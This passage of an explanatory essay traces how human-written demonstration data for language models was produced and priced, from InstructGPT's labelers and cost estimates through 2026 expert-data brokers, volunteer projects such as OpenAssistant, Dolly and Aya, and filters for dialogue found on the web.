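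All this contact takes up researchers' time, but the researchers' own disagreements suggest it was worthwhile. They agreed with each other on only 65% to 80% of comparisons when they judged separately, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the chat room, because discussing a particular pair of summaries helps people agree about that pair. Still, if even the people who wrote the instructions disagree that often when judging separately, written instructions alone will not resolve much of the disagreement.

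For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the onboarding, the chat room and the small team, partly because a small team is easier to talk to. Labelers had to work out what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, even when the prompt contained no instruction. For example, someone who typed the opening line of a story about a frog presumably wanted the rest of the story. If the intention was very unclear, the labeler could skip the prompt.

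OpenAI's researchers revised the instructions during the project as they found confusing passages. In the version for the model's final evaluation, they warned labelers that "football" need not mean the American game, and that a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail calls for a correction, since she never did. For borderline cases, labelers were to imagine which response they would want from a customer assistant. The researchers acknowledge that the data partly reflects their own preferences, because they wrote the rules and answered labelers' questions about edge cases.

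### From invented tasks to customers' prompts

OpenAI wanted examples of people giving a model instructions, but few customers gave instructions to the original GPT-3 because it did not follow them well. So to get started, OpenAI asked its labelers to write three kinds of prompts themselves.

For "plain" prompts, labelers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction along with several queries and the right response to each. "User-based" prompts drew on uses that companies described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants, one labeler read the applications and turned them into vague task descriptions, and other labelers wrote prompts to match.

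OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could then type instructions into the Playground and get useful answers, and OpenAI collected their prompts. Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI alerted them that it might use their prompts for training. It took no prompts from customers' finished products, where informed consent would have been harder to get. It also removed near-duplicates, limited each user to 200 prompts, and filtered the training prompts for personal information.

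That limit can hardly have affected the demonstrations. Customers whose prompts reached the demonstration training set contributed an average of 1.65 prompts each, which implies roughly 870 customers. Their prompts made up a small part of the set, and a few dozen labelers invented nearly all the rest.

### What the 13,000 demonstrations were

The usual figure of 13,000 demonstrations refers to the training set, which had 12,725 examples. Labelers wrote the prompts for 11,295 of these, and customers wrote the other 1,430. Another 1,653 examples went into a validation set, which OpenAI used to compare versions of the model during development. Someone had to write those responses too, so a cost estimate should count all 14,378 examples.

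Even so, labelers completed fewer than 14,378 separate tasks, because one few-shot task could yield several demonstrations. Suppose a labeler writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and supplies five tweets, each marked positive or negative. OpenAI could turn this into five demonstrations, each with the instruction and four marked tweets in the prompt and the label of the remaining tweet as the response. The labeler has written five one-word answers, probably within a few minutes.

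That arrangement still has as many answers as demonstrations. But Ouyang and colleagues also describe making several examples from one instruction by sampling different sets of its queries and responses, so the same answer can appear in the data more than once. The number of answers that people wrote is therefore probably somewhat below 14,378, and the number of separate writing tasks well below it. If, for example, 60% of the labeler examples came from instructions with five pairs each, the whole set would represent about 8,200 separate tasks.

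The lengths fit this picture:

| Source of the prompt | Examples | Mean prompt | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 12,845 | 437 tokens | 38 tokens | 18 tokens |
| Customers | 1,533 | 153 tokens | 88 tokens | 39 tokens |

Labeler prompts are long because many contain worked examples, and the responses to them are short because many are only a label or a phrase. Multiplying the number of demonstrations by the mean response length gives about 488,000 tokens of responses to labeler prompts and 135,000 to customer prompts, for a total of roughly 620,000 tokens, or around 470,000 words. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain more text, about 750,000 tokens, though that total includes prompts. The shortest response to a customer prompt has a length of zero, so at least one of the 14,378 InstructGPT demonstrations is blank.

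### What the set probably cost

A commonly quoted estimate of what these demonstrations cost, $130,000, comes from multiplying 13,000 pairs by an assumed price of $10 each, so its accuracy depends on that price. It is better to estimate the hours and the hourly pay separately, because each can be compared with figures from the same period.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, training and validation | 14,378 | Record |
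| Response text | about 620,000 tokens | Calculated from recorded means |
| Human feedback for all of InstructGPT | about 20,000 hours | Record |
| Time per demonstration | 5, 10 or 30 minutes | Assumption |
| Pay per hour | $10, $20 or $40 | Assumption |

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives the 20,000 hours as the human feedback used to fine-tune InstructGPT. Demonstrations can't account for all of them, because labelers also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 51,000 prompts, which must have taken most of the time. If each demonstration took 10 minutes, about 17,600 hours are left for ranking, or 21 minutes per prompt. If each took 30 minutes, 15 minutes per prompt are left. Both are believable, so we can't tell from the total how long a demonstration took.

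InstructGPT demonstrations probably took 5 to 15 minutes each on average, and 30 looks too long. *WebGPT* (2021), about an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, gives an average of around 15 minutes per demonstration. Those labelers had to search the web, open pages, pick out quotations and write an answer with references. Most InstructGPT demonstrations required much less work. Reading the average labeler prompt at 250 words a minute takes well under two minutes, and typing the average response takes another minute. Thinking takes longer, and for most of the set the labelers had to invent the prompt too.

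Wages are harder to estimate. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes a 2023 study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, where the researchers aimed to pay $10 an hour and the platform added a 40% fee. The workers labelled sentences, which is easier than writing, so $10 is a sensible lower end for writers' wages. For *SQuALITY* (2022), a set of summaries of long documents, researchers hired skilled writers on Upwork, most of them in the US, and paid $13 per writing task and $8 per review. If a writing task took 20 to 40 minutes, which is a guess, the writers earned roughly $20 to $39 an hour before bonuses.

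The InstructGPT labelers came from the same marketplace, but many lived in countries with lower wages, so $20 is a reasonable middle value. The satisfaction survey doesn't give the pay rate, but 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral.

| Time per demonstration | Total hours | At $10 | At $20 | At $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,198 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
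| 10 minutes | 2,396 | $24,000 | $48,000 | $96,000 |
| 30 minutes | 7,189 | $72,000 | $144,000 | $288,000 |

If each demonstration took 5 to 15 minutes to write, at $10 to $40 an hour, the writing cost between $12,000 and $144,000. A reasonable single guess is $50,000, or about $3.50 per demonstration. The popular estimate of $130,000 is near the top of the range and implies a price of roughly 30 cents a word, which is a lot for text that consists largely of labels and one-line answers.

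These figures cover only the writing. The full bill also included the screening test, the onboarding, the vendors' margins and the researchers' hours in the chat room. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that some of the labelers' answers served only as quality checks and that the researchers threw out the data of poor workers, so counting finished labels understates the cost. Adding 40% for these extra expenses, a number borrowed from Mechanical Turk's fee, would raise the single guess to about $70,000 and the top of the range to about $200,000.

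### People against computing power

Training on the demonstrations took very little computing. Ouyang and colleagues put SFT of the largest model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days, even with 16 passes through the data. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine performing a million billion operations a second.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than 700 times as much. The final model, which was also trained with RL, took 60.

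Assuming a rented chip sustains 40 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a petaflop/s-day would cost $1,200. At that price, the SFT run would cost about $6,000 and the pretraining of GPT-3 about $4.4 million. The demonstrations, at $50,000, would cost around eight times as much as the SFT run but about 1% as much as pretraining. OpenAI tried five learning rates for the largest model, so a fair comparison would include the additional SFT runs.

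The whole project's 20,000 hours of human feedback would cost $400,000 at $20 an hour, compared with less than $80,000 for one SFT run and one final training run of the largest model. People were therefore probably the larger expense already in 2022, though both expenses were small compared with pretraining. Labelers preferred the responses of OpenAI's resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at that point, spending on human feedback was a better investment than training larger models. The demonstrations were only partly responsible for the small model's better ratings, because it had also been trained with RL based on the comparisons.

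### Expert pay in 2026

By 2026 the typical employer was a broker between the laboratories and the workers. Mercor, one of the largest, started in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, collects Mercor's advertisements. The average pay on the company's page for experts is $111 an hour. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told the US magazine *Fast Company* that the average was around $125.

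AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised pay across platforms. It takes the median rate on each platform, here for the four weeks up to December 4, 2026:

| Field | Mercor's advertised range | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110 to $250 | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $60 to $150 | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
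| Finance | $60 to $180 | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | – | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Pay differs greatly between platforms, only partly because they recruit in different countries. Among jobs open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. A single "price of expert data" is therefore not very useful. Jobs with the same title can also involve quite different work, from writing a new clinical case to checking whether a chatbot discussed one politely.

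Most AI trainers earn much less than the experts. The average trainer earns $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25, according to a Mercor summary of figures from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed, reported by Dagens PS. This pay is about the same as the wages assumed above for 2022, before adjusting for inflation.

Advertised rates also overstate what people take home, because platforms often pay only for time spent on a task. The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications freelancer who had been billing 20 hours a week until the client cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers on the project. In the final two weeks, the freelancer had three billable hours in total and spent a lot of unpaid time waiting at a screen. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included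 unpaid waiting time. According to Dagens PS, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company promising Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

### What the laboratories spend

As of 2026, Mercor says on its website that it pays experts more than $4 million a day. At the advertised average of $111 an hour, that is about 36,000 hours of work a day. All the human feedback for InstructGPT took 20,000 hours, a little more than half as much.

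Mercor said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, in a feature republished in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). With that many workers, each would earn a little over $900 a week, or eight to nine hours' pay at the average rate. So for most of them this is probably a side job, or full-time work that comes in bursts.

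The brokers' revenue is a rough guide to what laboratories spend. In June 2026 Mercor's gross revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. Four months earlier the rate was $1 billion according to Dagens PS, but $760 million according to Bianet. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to *Fast Company*.

Payments of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year. If the payments and the $2 billion in revenue cover the same period, experts receive roughly 73% of what Mercor's clients pay, and a client pays about $150 for an hour that earns an expert $111. The estimate is loose because the two figures may be months apart and the business was growing quickly. Only part of this spending is on demonstrations. Much of it pays for grading and for writing problems, and some for things like recorded speech.

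### Problems, answer keys and imaginary companies

The feature republished by 凤凰网 draws on interviews with more than 30 workers and shows clearly what kind of data is being sold. A freelance writer identified as Katya joined a project where several hundred people were inventing requests that users might make of a chatbot. They wrote an ideal response to each request, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and another group of workers reviewed the results.

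The ideal response, which the industry calls a golden output, is a demonstration as the term was used in 2022. The list of criteria, called a rubric, is new. It breaks a judgment about quality into points that another person or a model can check, so it can be used to verify model-written responses. Legal memos and advertisements have no automatic test like those for code, and rubrics are an attempt to create one.

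Some clients also want the reasoning behind the ideal answer, so workers explain every step towards it in the style of a chatbot's internal monologue. This shows the model how to work through a similar task.

Clients often want only problems that their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". These are harder to find than one might expect. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may still tell a passenger to change between two railway lines that never meet, but someone has to discover that weakness.

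The most elaborate product is a record of office work at a fictional company. Mercor forms teams of lawyers, consultants, bankers or teachers and gives each team its own email accounts, calendars and chat. The members act out a project and produce a hundred or more documents. In one case, a fictional mining company was considering whether to enter the data centre business. One worker remembered spending 16 hours a day for several days on such files. A second team then looked for tasks based on the files that a model would fail, and wrote golden outputs and rubrics for them. Since many tasks can use the same set of files, the cost per task is lower than the effort might suggest.

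### Why the price of an example rose

A typical InstructGPT demonstration cost $3.50, but a task that takes an expert several hours can cost hundreds of dollars. For example, the retail specialist in the 凤凰网 feature first had eight hours, and later three and a half, to build a problem that a model could not solve. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor, such a task would pay about $160 to $360. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, it would pay about $390 to $890.

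Higher hourly pay explains only part of this, and the larger change is in how much work one useful example requires. The increase from an assumed $20 an hour to $111 is a factor of five or six, and most of it reflects hiring a different kind of person. Nearly every worker interviewed for the feature described rising demands, shorter time limits and lower pay as a project went on. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, for harder work.

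A model that can already summarise an article gains little from another human-written summary, and a model can write any extra summaries a developer wants far more cheaply. People are left to demonstrate the tasks that models still fail. As models improve, finding such tasks takes rarer skills, and the tasks tend to be longer. Reviewers need similar skills, so review gets more expensive too.

Stumpers bring a further cost, because a worker may have to discard many problems to find one that the model gets wrong. The cost of a usable example is then

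$$C = \frac{w\,t}{q} + w\,a$$

where $w$ is the hourly cost of the expert, $t$ the hours needed to draft one candidate problem, $q$ the share of candidates that the model fails, and $a$ the hours needed afterwards for the ideal answer, the rubric and the review.

An expert who costs $100 an hour might take one hour to draft a problem and, if the model fails it, two more to write the answer and rubric. If the model fails half the problems, a usable example costs $400. If an improved model fails only one in ten, the cost rises to $1,200. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, has run into this difficulty. Grechuk writes problems that seem safe from any model for two years, but the newest ChatGPT answers them within half an hour.

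Demand also affects pay. Foody says the laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. As a broker's chief executive, he has an incentive to say this, but other platforms also advertise high rates for the same professions, which makes a shortage of some experts believable. A doctor has other ways to earn $150 an hour, while an unemployed copywriter may have to accept whatever the platform offers, which would explain why pay can rise for one and fall for the other.

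Estimates of the cost of data relative to computing have also risen. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* considers SkyRL-SQL, a model trained to write database queries with 600 high-quality examples and $360 of computing. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $60,000, about 167 times as much as the computing. For a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, the same assumption gives $14 million for 140,000 examples, 28 times the cost of the extra computing. Both cases concern RL rather than demonstrations, and the computing costs leave out the pretraining of the base model. The $100 figure also assumes that a person labeled each example, which may not be how the developers got them. For a task that takes an expert several hours, though, $100 is too low.

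### Workers who use chatbots

The brokers sell their data as the work of human experts, and all of them forbid workers to use AI. But a worker who can earn $45 an hour for writing can paste the task into a chatbot instead, and those who know chatbots best can do this most effectively.

The retail specialist did so after the time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. According to 凤凰网, the worker switched off the monitoring software, gave a draft problem to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they could not answer it. The worker then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had that chatbot make the text sound more human.

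This is one person's account and doesn't show how many others do the same. Employees of the data companies describe keeping out machine-written material as a constant battle, which suggests that the problem is fairly common. They too have an interest in the matter, since their companies sell guaranteed human work.

The time limits also make it hard for managers to tell how long tasks take. A television writer called Chris in the same feature read instructions with the timer off and, when a task ran over, stopped the timer and finished it without pay. A manager can't distinguish a worker who does this from one who is fast or one who uses a chatbot. The recorded times fall, the lower limit appears reasonable, and honest workers find it harder to keep up. The companies defend monitoring software as a way to measure hours and prevent cheating, but it can't correct for work that people do while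 it is off.

OpenAI's early projects were less exposed to this problem because good chatbots were not yet available to the labelers, and because the summarization and *WebGPT* projects paid by the hour rather than by the task. Hourly pay makes slow workers expensive, and the WebGPT researchers used a paid trial and manual checks to find good ones. Five of the project's 56 contractors produced about half the data. A small group of trusted writers is easier to supervise, but the model then learns the habits of very few people.

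A chatbot does more harm when it writes the golden output than when it writes the stumper. The client can test a stumper by running the model on it to see whether the model fails, and if the problem is realistic and has a correct answer, it may be useful whoever wrote it. There is no equivalent test for the golden output. A reviewer may notice factual errors, but a fluent answer from a chatbot can pass, and the new model then learns to imitate the old one. The laboratory could have bought that answer directly from a model for a tiny fraction of the price, and would have known that a model wrote it.

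## Demonstrations written by volunteers and employees

People who write demonstrations without being paid for them add no wage costs, and they have less reason than workers paid by the task to paste in a chatbot's answers. Three projects begun around 2023 tested this approach. OpenAssistant and Aya relied on volunteers, while the software company Databricks asked its own staff.

### How OpenAssistant divided the work

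Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT from conversations that volunteers wrote on a website. Volunteers can leave at any moment, so the developers split each conversation into small steps that different people could take. There were five kinds of task:

- writing an opening prompt
- replying as the assistant
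- replying as the "prompter", the person talking to the assistant
- labelling a message for spam, rule-breaking and quality
- ranking two or more assistant replies to the same message

The messages formed a tree with the opening prompt as its root. Each message could have several replies, and any path down from the root was a single conversation.

Suppose a volunteer asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive during a three-week holiday. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the website used a lottery to limit how many went forward at a time. If the sourdough question is drawn, three other volunteers check it for spam and quality. Two people then answer as the assistant, one suggesting the fridge and the other drying the starter. Each answer gets one follow-up question, and each follow-up gets two assistant replies. That makes nine messages, the target size for a tree. These numbers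 come from one published list of settings, which changed during the project.

Three volunteers also label each message, and three rank each of the three pairs of competing answers. The software merges the rankings with a voting method that gives priority to the strongest majorities. In all, the tree requires nine writing tasks, 27 labelling tasks and nine ranking tasks, and yields six assistant replies that can serve as demonstrations, plus three comparisons.

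Volunteers earned points that counted towards public leaderboards. They earned more for an assistant reply than for an opening prompt, but got many of those points only if other people later ranked the reply highly. They could lose points for spam and unpopular answers. The website automatically removed messages that several volunteers flagged as spam, and human moderators reviewed other violations. Moderators also had a private leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked volunteers by negative labels, reports and downvotes, so a few moderators could start with the people most likely to be causing trouble.

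This process removed 3,422 messages from a sample of 74,781 in finished trees, or just under 5%. An automatic detector gave the deleted messages an average toxicity of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the rest. Both figures are low, so toxicity was probably not the main reason for most deletions. Some messages were wrong or badly written, and others were deleted only because they replied to a deleted message.

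### Many more prompts than the answers could keep up with

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 66,497 conversation trees. Only 10,968 of the trees are complete, and these contain 92,365 messages. Another 52,159 trees, or 78% of the total, consist of an opening prompt that nobody answered.

Many volunteers said that replying as the assistant was the task they enjoyed most, but the trees needed far more replies than they wrote. The dataset contains 69,614 assistant replies, slightly more than the number of opening prompts. A tree like the sourdough one needs six assistant replies for its single opening prompt, so finishing every tree would have taken about 400,000 replies. The lottery also held prompts back on purpose, so some of them may never have reached anyone willing to answer.

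Effort seems to affect which tasks volunteers choose more than enjoyment does. Anyone can think of a question in a minute, but a good answer may require research, and the guidelines told volunteers to include only information they had checked against credible sources. Labelling and ranking, which are also quick, must have made up roughly three-quarters of all tasks. A paying developer can order more answers, while OpenAssistant could only offer points and limit the supply of the popular task.

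### Whose habits the model would learn

Volunteers completed an average of 46 tasks each, but the number varied widely. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of heavy contributors wrote a significant share of the messages, and warn that the data over-represents these contributors' interests. Checks by other volunteers help with spam and obvious errors, but are less effective at correcting for preferences that the whole community shares.

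The volunteers appear to have been a narrow group. Of the 270 who answered the researchers' survey, about 2% of the total, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The researchers advertised the survey in English on the project's chat server, so it probably missed many people who contributed briefly or in other languages. The volunteers as a whole may have been somewhat more varied, but they would have to differ greatly from the respondents to resemble the public.

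Publicity strongly affected which languages OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote in. Of the messages counted on the project's dataset page, about 45% are in English, 27% in Spanish, 6% in Russian and only 3% in Chinese. The project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to promotion by prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A developer who wants coverage of a particular language can hardly count on similar publicity.

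The researchers classify 8,576 of the dataset's messages, about 5%, as synthetic. Others probably got in unnoticed, because ChatGPT was already popular and some volunteers pasted in its answers even though they weren't being paid. The project banned people it caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but the search misses copied answers if the volunteer deletes the phrase.

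### What the models gained, and why the project ended

The OpenAssistant researchers trained Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter base model, and asked people to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Leaving out ties, people preferred the OpenAssistant model in 48.3% of 5,889 comparisons. The published margin of error is 1.28 percentage points, but it is probably too small, because the comparisons came from 348 submissions and answers from the same person are not independent.

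This is a good result for an open model of that size, at least in human preference. On standard benchmarks, the same base model did not improve, scoring 60.33 before training and 60.28 after, although the paper describes the improvements across models as consistent. Both findings would make sense if the demonstrations mainly taught the model how to answer, since these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense.

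Later models are not a clean test of the volunteers' work because they were also trained on other data. One recipe for Falcon 40B, a larger base model, used about 88,000 examples, only a third of them from OpenAssistant. It also included 14,250 examples from Dolly and 16,963 from Vicuna, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAssistant was founded on human writing, but it added model-written answers to improve its assistant.

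The founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the end of the project in October 2023, about ten months after it began. In *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the software developer Simon Willison summarises the reasons: other teams were using the data, but running the infrastructure and moderation took more effort than the organisers could justify. Although volunteers wrote for free, the project still needed servers, software and people to watch the Trollboard. LAION, the open-source group that hosted the project, points to a final version of the dataset called oasst2. OpenAssistant conversations also appear in later training sets. One of these, on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a Spanish list of five capitals beginning with K.

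### Dolly: a contest among employees

Databricks wanted human-written examples because customers were asking whether they could use its Dolly model commercially. The first Dolly cost $30 to train and used Alpaca's OpenAI-generated examples. Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023) explains that commercial use was probably not allowed, because OpenAI's terms sought to prevent anyone from using its models' output to build a competitor.

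The company therefore ran a contest among its roughly 5,000 employees in March and April 2023. They wrote about 15,000 pairs in eight categories, seven taken from InstructGPT and one left open. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the tasks ranged from explaining why people like comedy films to summarising passages from Wikipedia, the only web source employees could use. According to Search Engine Journal, halfway through the contest employees could also answer colleagues' questions, choosing ones they could reasonably be expected to get right.

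Asking staff was a very quick way to find writers, but it wasn't free. If each pair took ten minutes, the set took 2,500 hours of work. At an assumed $75 an hour for employees of a software company, that comes to about $190,000, well above the $50,000 estimated earlier for writing InstructGPT's demonstrations. This cost is easy to miss because salaries cover it. If employees wrote in their spare time, the company paid less and they did some of the work unpaid.

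The tasks covered by Databricks' examples depended on who worked there. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that the staff were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians among them. He argued that this mattered less for business uses. The resulting model, Dolly 2.0, used the same Pythia family as OpenAssistant. Microsoft's *databricks dolly v2 12b*, a copy of the model's documentation, lists several weaknesses and notes that Dolly lacked the original model's ability to write letters. A gap in the examples may be the reason, but the documentation doesn't establish the cause.

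Dolly's lasting contribution was its dataset, which anyone could use and modify, including for commercial products. OpenAssistant added it to a training mix within months, and Aya later did the same after translating it into 101 languages.

### Aya: volunteers in 65 languages

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, started the Aya project because nearly all existing demonstrations were in English. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and that the year-long project produced 204,114 prompt-response pairs. About 2% of the pairs are in English.

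| | OpenAssistant | Dolly | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | over 13,500 volunteers | about 5,000 employees | 2,997 registered volunteers |
| Incentive | points, levels, leaderboards | contest | points, leaderboards, gifts |
| Responses | 69,614 | about 15,000 | 204,114 |
| Responses per contributor | about 5 | about 3 | about 68 |
| Languages | 35 | 1 | 65 |

Aya's output per person is much higher partly because its total includes edited pairs. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch, and the other 65,270 are edited versions of existing pairs. Of those, 43,641 are edits of pairs that other Aya volunteers had written, so about a fifth of the dataset closely resembles another part of it. Editing was still a useful task for beginners because it showed them what a demonstration looks like.

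Volunteers earned two points for an original pair and up to three for an edit. Halfway through the project, the organisers added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Responses then became noticeably longer, and the number of contributions rose. An example's length was only weakly correlated with its approval rate (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation.

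Volunteers approved of about 81% of the project's original pairs, compared with about 50% for xP3, a collection that uses templates to convert existing datasets into instructions. The voters belonged to the community that wrote the pairs, which may have raised the first figure. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a model trained on 199,500 of the pairs, in 64 languages, and on other data. The model's abilities are therefore weak evidence of how much the volunteers' pairs contributed.

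The work was even more concentrated than the totals suggest. Half the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. For many languages, a model trained on Aya therefore learns the knowledge and phrasing of a few people. The number of pairs also varied widely, from 14,597 in Malagasy, the most of any language, to 79 in Kurdish.

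One prolific contributor also misunderstood the task and made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, using part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the response. Such pairs teach a model to continue text, which is the behavior SFT is supposed to replace. They would do little harm in a language with dozens of writers, but could make up much of the data in a language with only a few.

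### What volunteers can still supply

The regions whose languages technology serves best did not contribute the most to Aya. African languages received 27.4% of contributions, although they were only 14 of the 101 languages on the original list. European languages were 42 of the 101, but all regions outside Asia and Africa, including Europe and Latin America, together accounted for 13.8%. Singh and colleagues suggest several reasons, including how much time people could spare and whether they felt that current technology served their language badly. They did not test these, but the last one fits volunteers' stated motives. The organiser for Malagasy hoped to use the data for apps that would help people who cannot read. Telugu volunteers added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find, because chatbots had little knowledge of the form.

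Machine translation can't easily replace such contributions. One Dolly question asks whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. A translation system turned the two options into Spanish words meaning "discouraged" and "tired", which made the question impossible to answer. Cohere paid professionals to correct translated test prompts, but only in six languages, including Spanish, French and Arabic, for which translators are easy to hire. For Malagasy or Wolof, a motivated community may be easier to find than a paid supplier, and models can invent plausible text in a small language that no one on the development team can check.

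Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that data workers usually apply values that managers or clients have chosen. But Aya's volunteers had some say in the work, and argued with the organisers about what counted as a separate language and how the dataset should represent theirs.

Volunteers are still not dependable. Aya contributors were active on an average of five days. Work on Burmese began with 35 enthusiastic volunteers but stopped as civil war spread in Myanmar, and the organiser for Armenian left because of another conflict. Even thanking contributors was difficult, since sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. Unpaid volunteers seem poorly suited to the long expert tasks that laboratories pay for in 2026.

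But people still readily share prompts. In the 2026 study of ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, donors gave an average of about 160 conversations each. They had already typed the questions for their own purposes, so sharing them took little extra effort. The answers in those conversations came from ChatGPT.

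## Filtering dialogue and answers from the internet

The internet holds a huge amount of conversation and advice that people wrote for each other. If developers can select the useful parts automatically, they can get training examples without paying writers or organising volunteers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this in 2021 with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

### DeepMind's dialogue filter

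*Scaling Language Models* (2021) identifies dialogue by layout alone. Its filter searches web pages for at least six consecutive paragraphs that each begin with a label, such as "Q." or "Dr Smith -". The odd-numbered paragraphs must all share one label, and the even-numbered ones another. This catches most text that looks like a printed interview between two people.

Suppose a gardening website has a page about tomatoes with three passages:

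| Passage | How its paragraphs begin | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| A plant doctor answers three questions about blight | Q., A., Q., A., Q., A. | Keeps it, rightly |
| A grower called Ana answers four questions on the radio | Host:, Ana:, Host:, Ana:, no label, Host:, Ana:, Host:, Ana: | Drops it, wrongly |
| Arguments for and against buying a greenhouse | Pro:, Con:, Pro:, Con:, Pro:, Con: | Keeps it, wrongly |

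Ana's second answer continues into another paragraph that has no label. That splits the interview into two runs of four paragraphs, both too short to pass. The greenhouse list passes because the program doesn't check what the paragraphs are about. A looser rule that allowed unlabelled paragraphs would keep Ana's interview, but it would also let in more text that isn't dialogue.

DeepMind's researchers wrote that the rule reliably finds high-quality dialogue, though they gave no error rate. They applied it to MassiveWeb, their collection of web pages, and fine-tuned Gopher on the result for about 5 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times the total length of the responses in InstructGPT's demonstrations. The 5 billion figure counts all the tokens processed in training, including any repeats, so the dataset itself may be smaller.

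The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with the original Gopher. They gave both models the same prompt of about 800 tokens, a sample conversation they had written between a user and a polite, knowledgeable assistant. At each turn of a new conversation, raters saw one reply from each model and picked the better one. Across 1,400 ratings, the raters preferred the fine-tuned model 50% of the time, plus or minus four points.

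The result surprised the researchers and is discouraging for fine-tuning on dialogue found online. But both models had the prompt, so the test shows only that this fine-tuning added nothing noticeable to a model with a good prompt, not that prompting and fine-tuning work equally well. MassiveWeb was also part of Gopher's pretraining data, so the model had probably already seen many of these conversations.

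### What found dialogue lacks

Without the prompt, Gopher answered the question "What am I thinking?" with a diary entry about lying awake at 12:37 on a Friday night. Training on interviews should at least teach a model to take turns, but it doesn't teach the model to be an assistant, because few people in dialogue from the internet behave like one. For example, if an interviewer asks a musician about future plans and the musician describes the next album, a model that imitates the answer learns to claim that it is making an album.

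In DeepMind's hand-written prompt, the assistant declines to give political opinions, asks the user to rephrase a string of random letters, and recommends seeing a doctor about a tingling leg. Interviews rarely contain responses like these, so a developer could filter a great many interviews without finding good examples.

Outsiders also often can't tell what the speakers want. If one person writes "Did it work?" and the other replies "Same as last time", both may understand, but nobody else can tell whether the reply is good. InstructGPT's labelers could skip unclear exchanges, but a program that checks only labels can't, and it can't tell a helpful answer from an evasion or a joke.

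Some earlier dialogue models, including Facebook's BlenderBot, learned from Reddit threads, where each comment can serve as a response to the one above it. Reddit has a vast supply of casual conversation, but also many insults and confidently stated errors.

### Question-and-answer sites and how-to pages

Question-and-answer sites are a better source than general dialogue, because one person has asked for help and others have tried to give it. Readers also vote on the answers, and developers can easily use these votes to estimate quality.

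Vote counts work best as a filter when combined with minimum and maximum lengths. For example, a baking forum question about dense bread might get three replies: a one-line joke with 212 votes, a 180-word explanation of underproofing with 95 votes, and a 1,500-word family history and recipe with 40 votes. A developer who keeps answers of 50 to 500 words with at least 20 votes would get only the explanation. Zhou and colleagues used similar filters to pick forum answers for LIMA.

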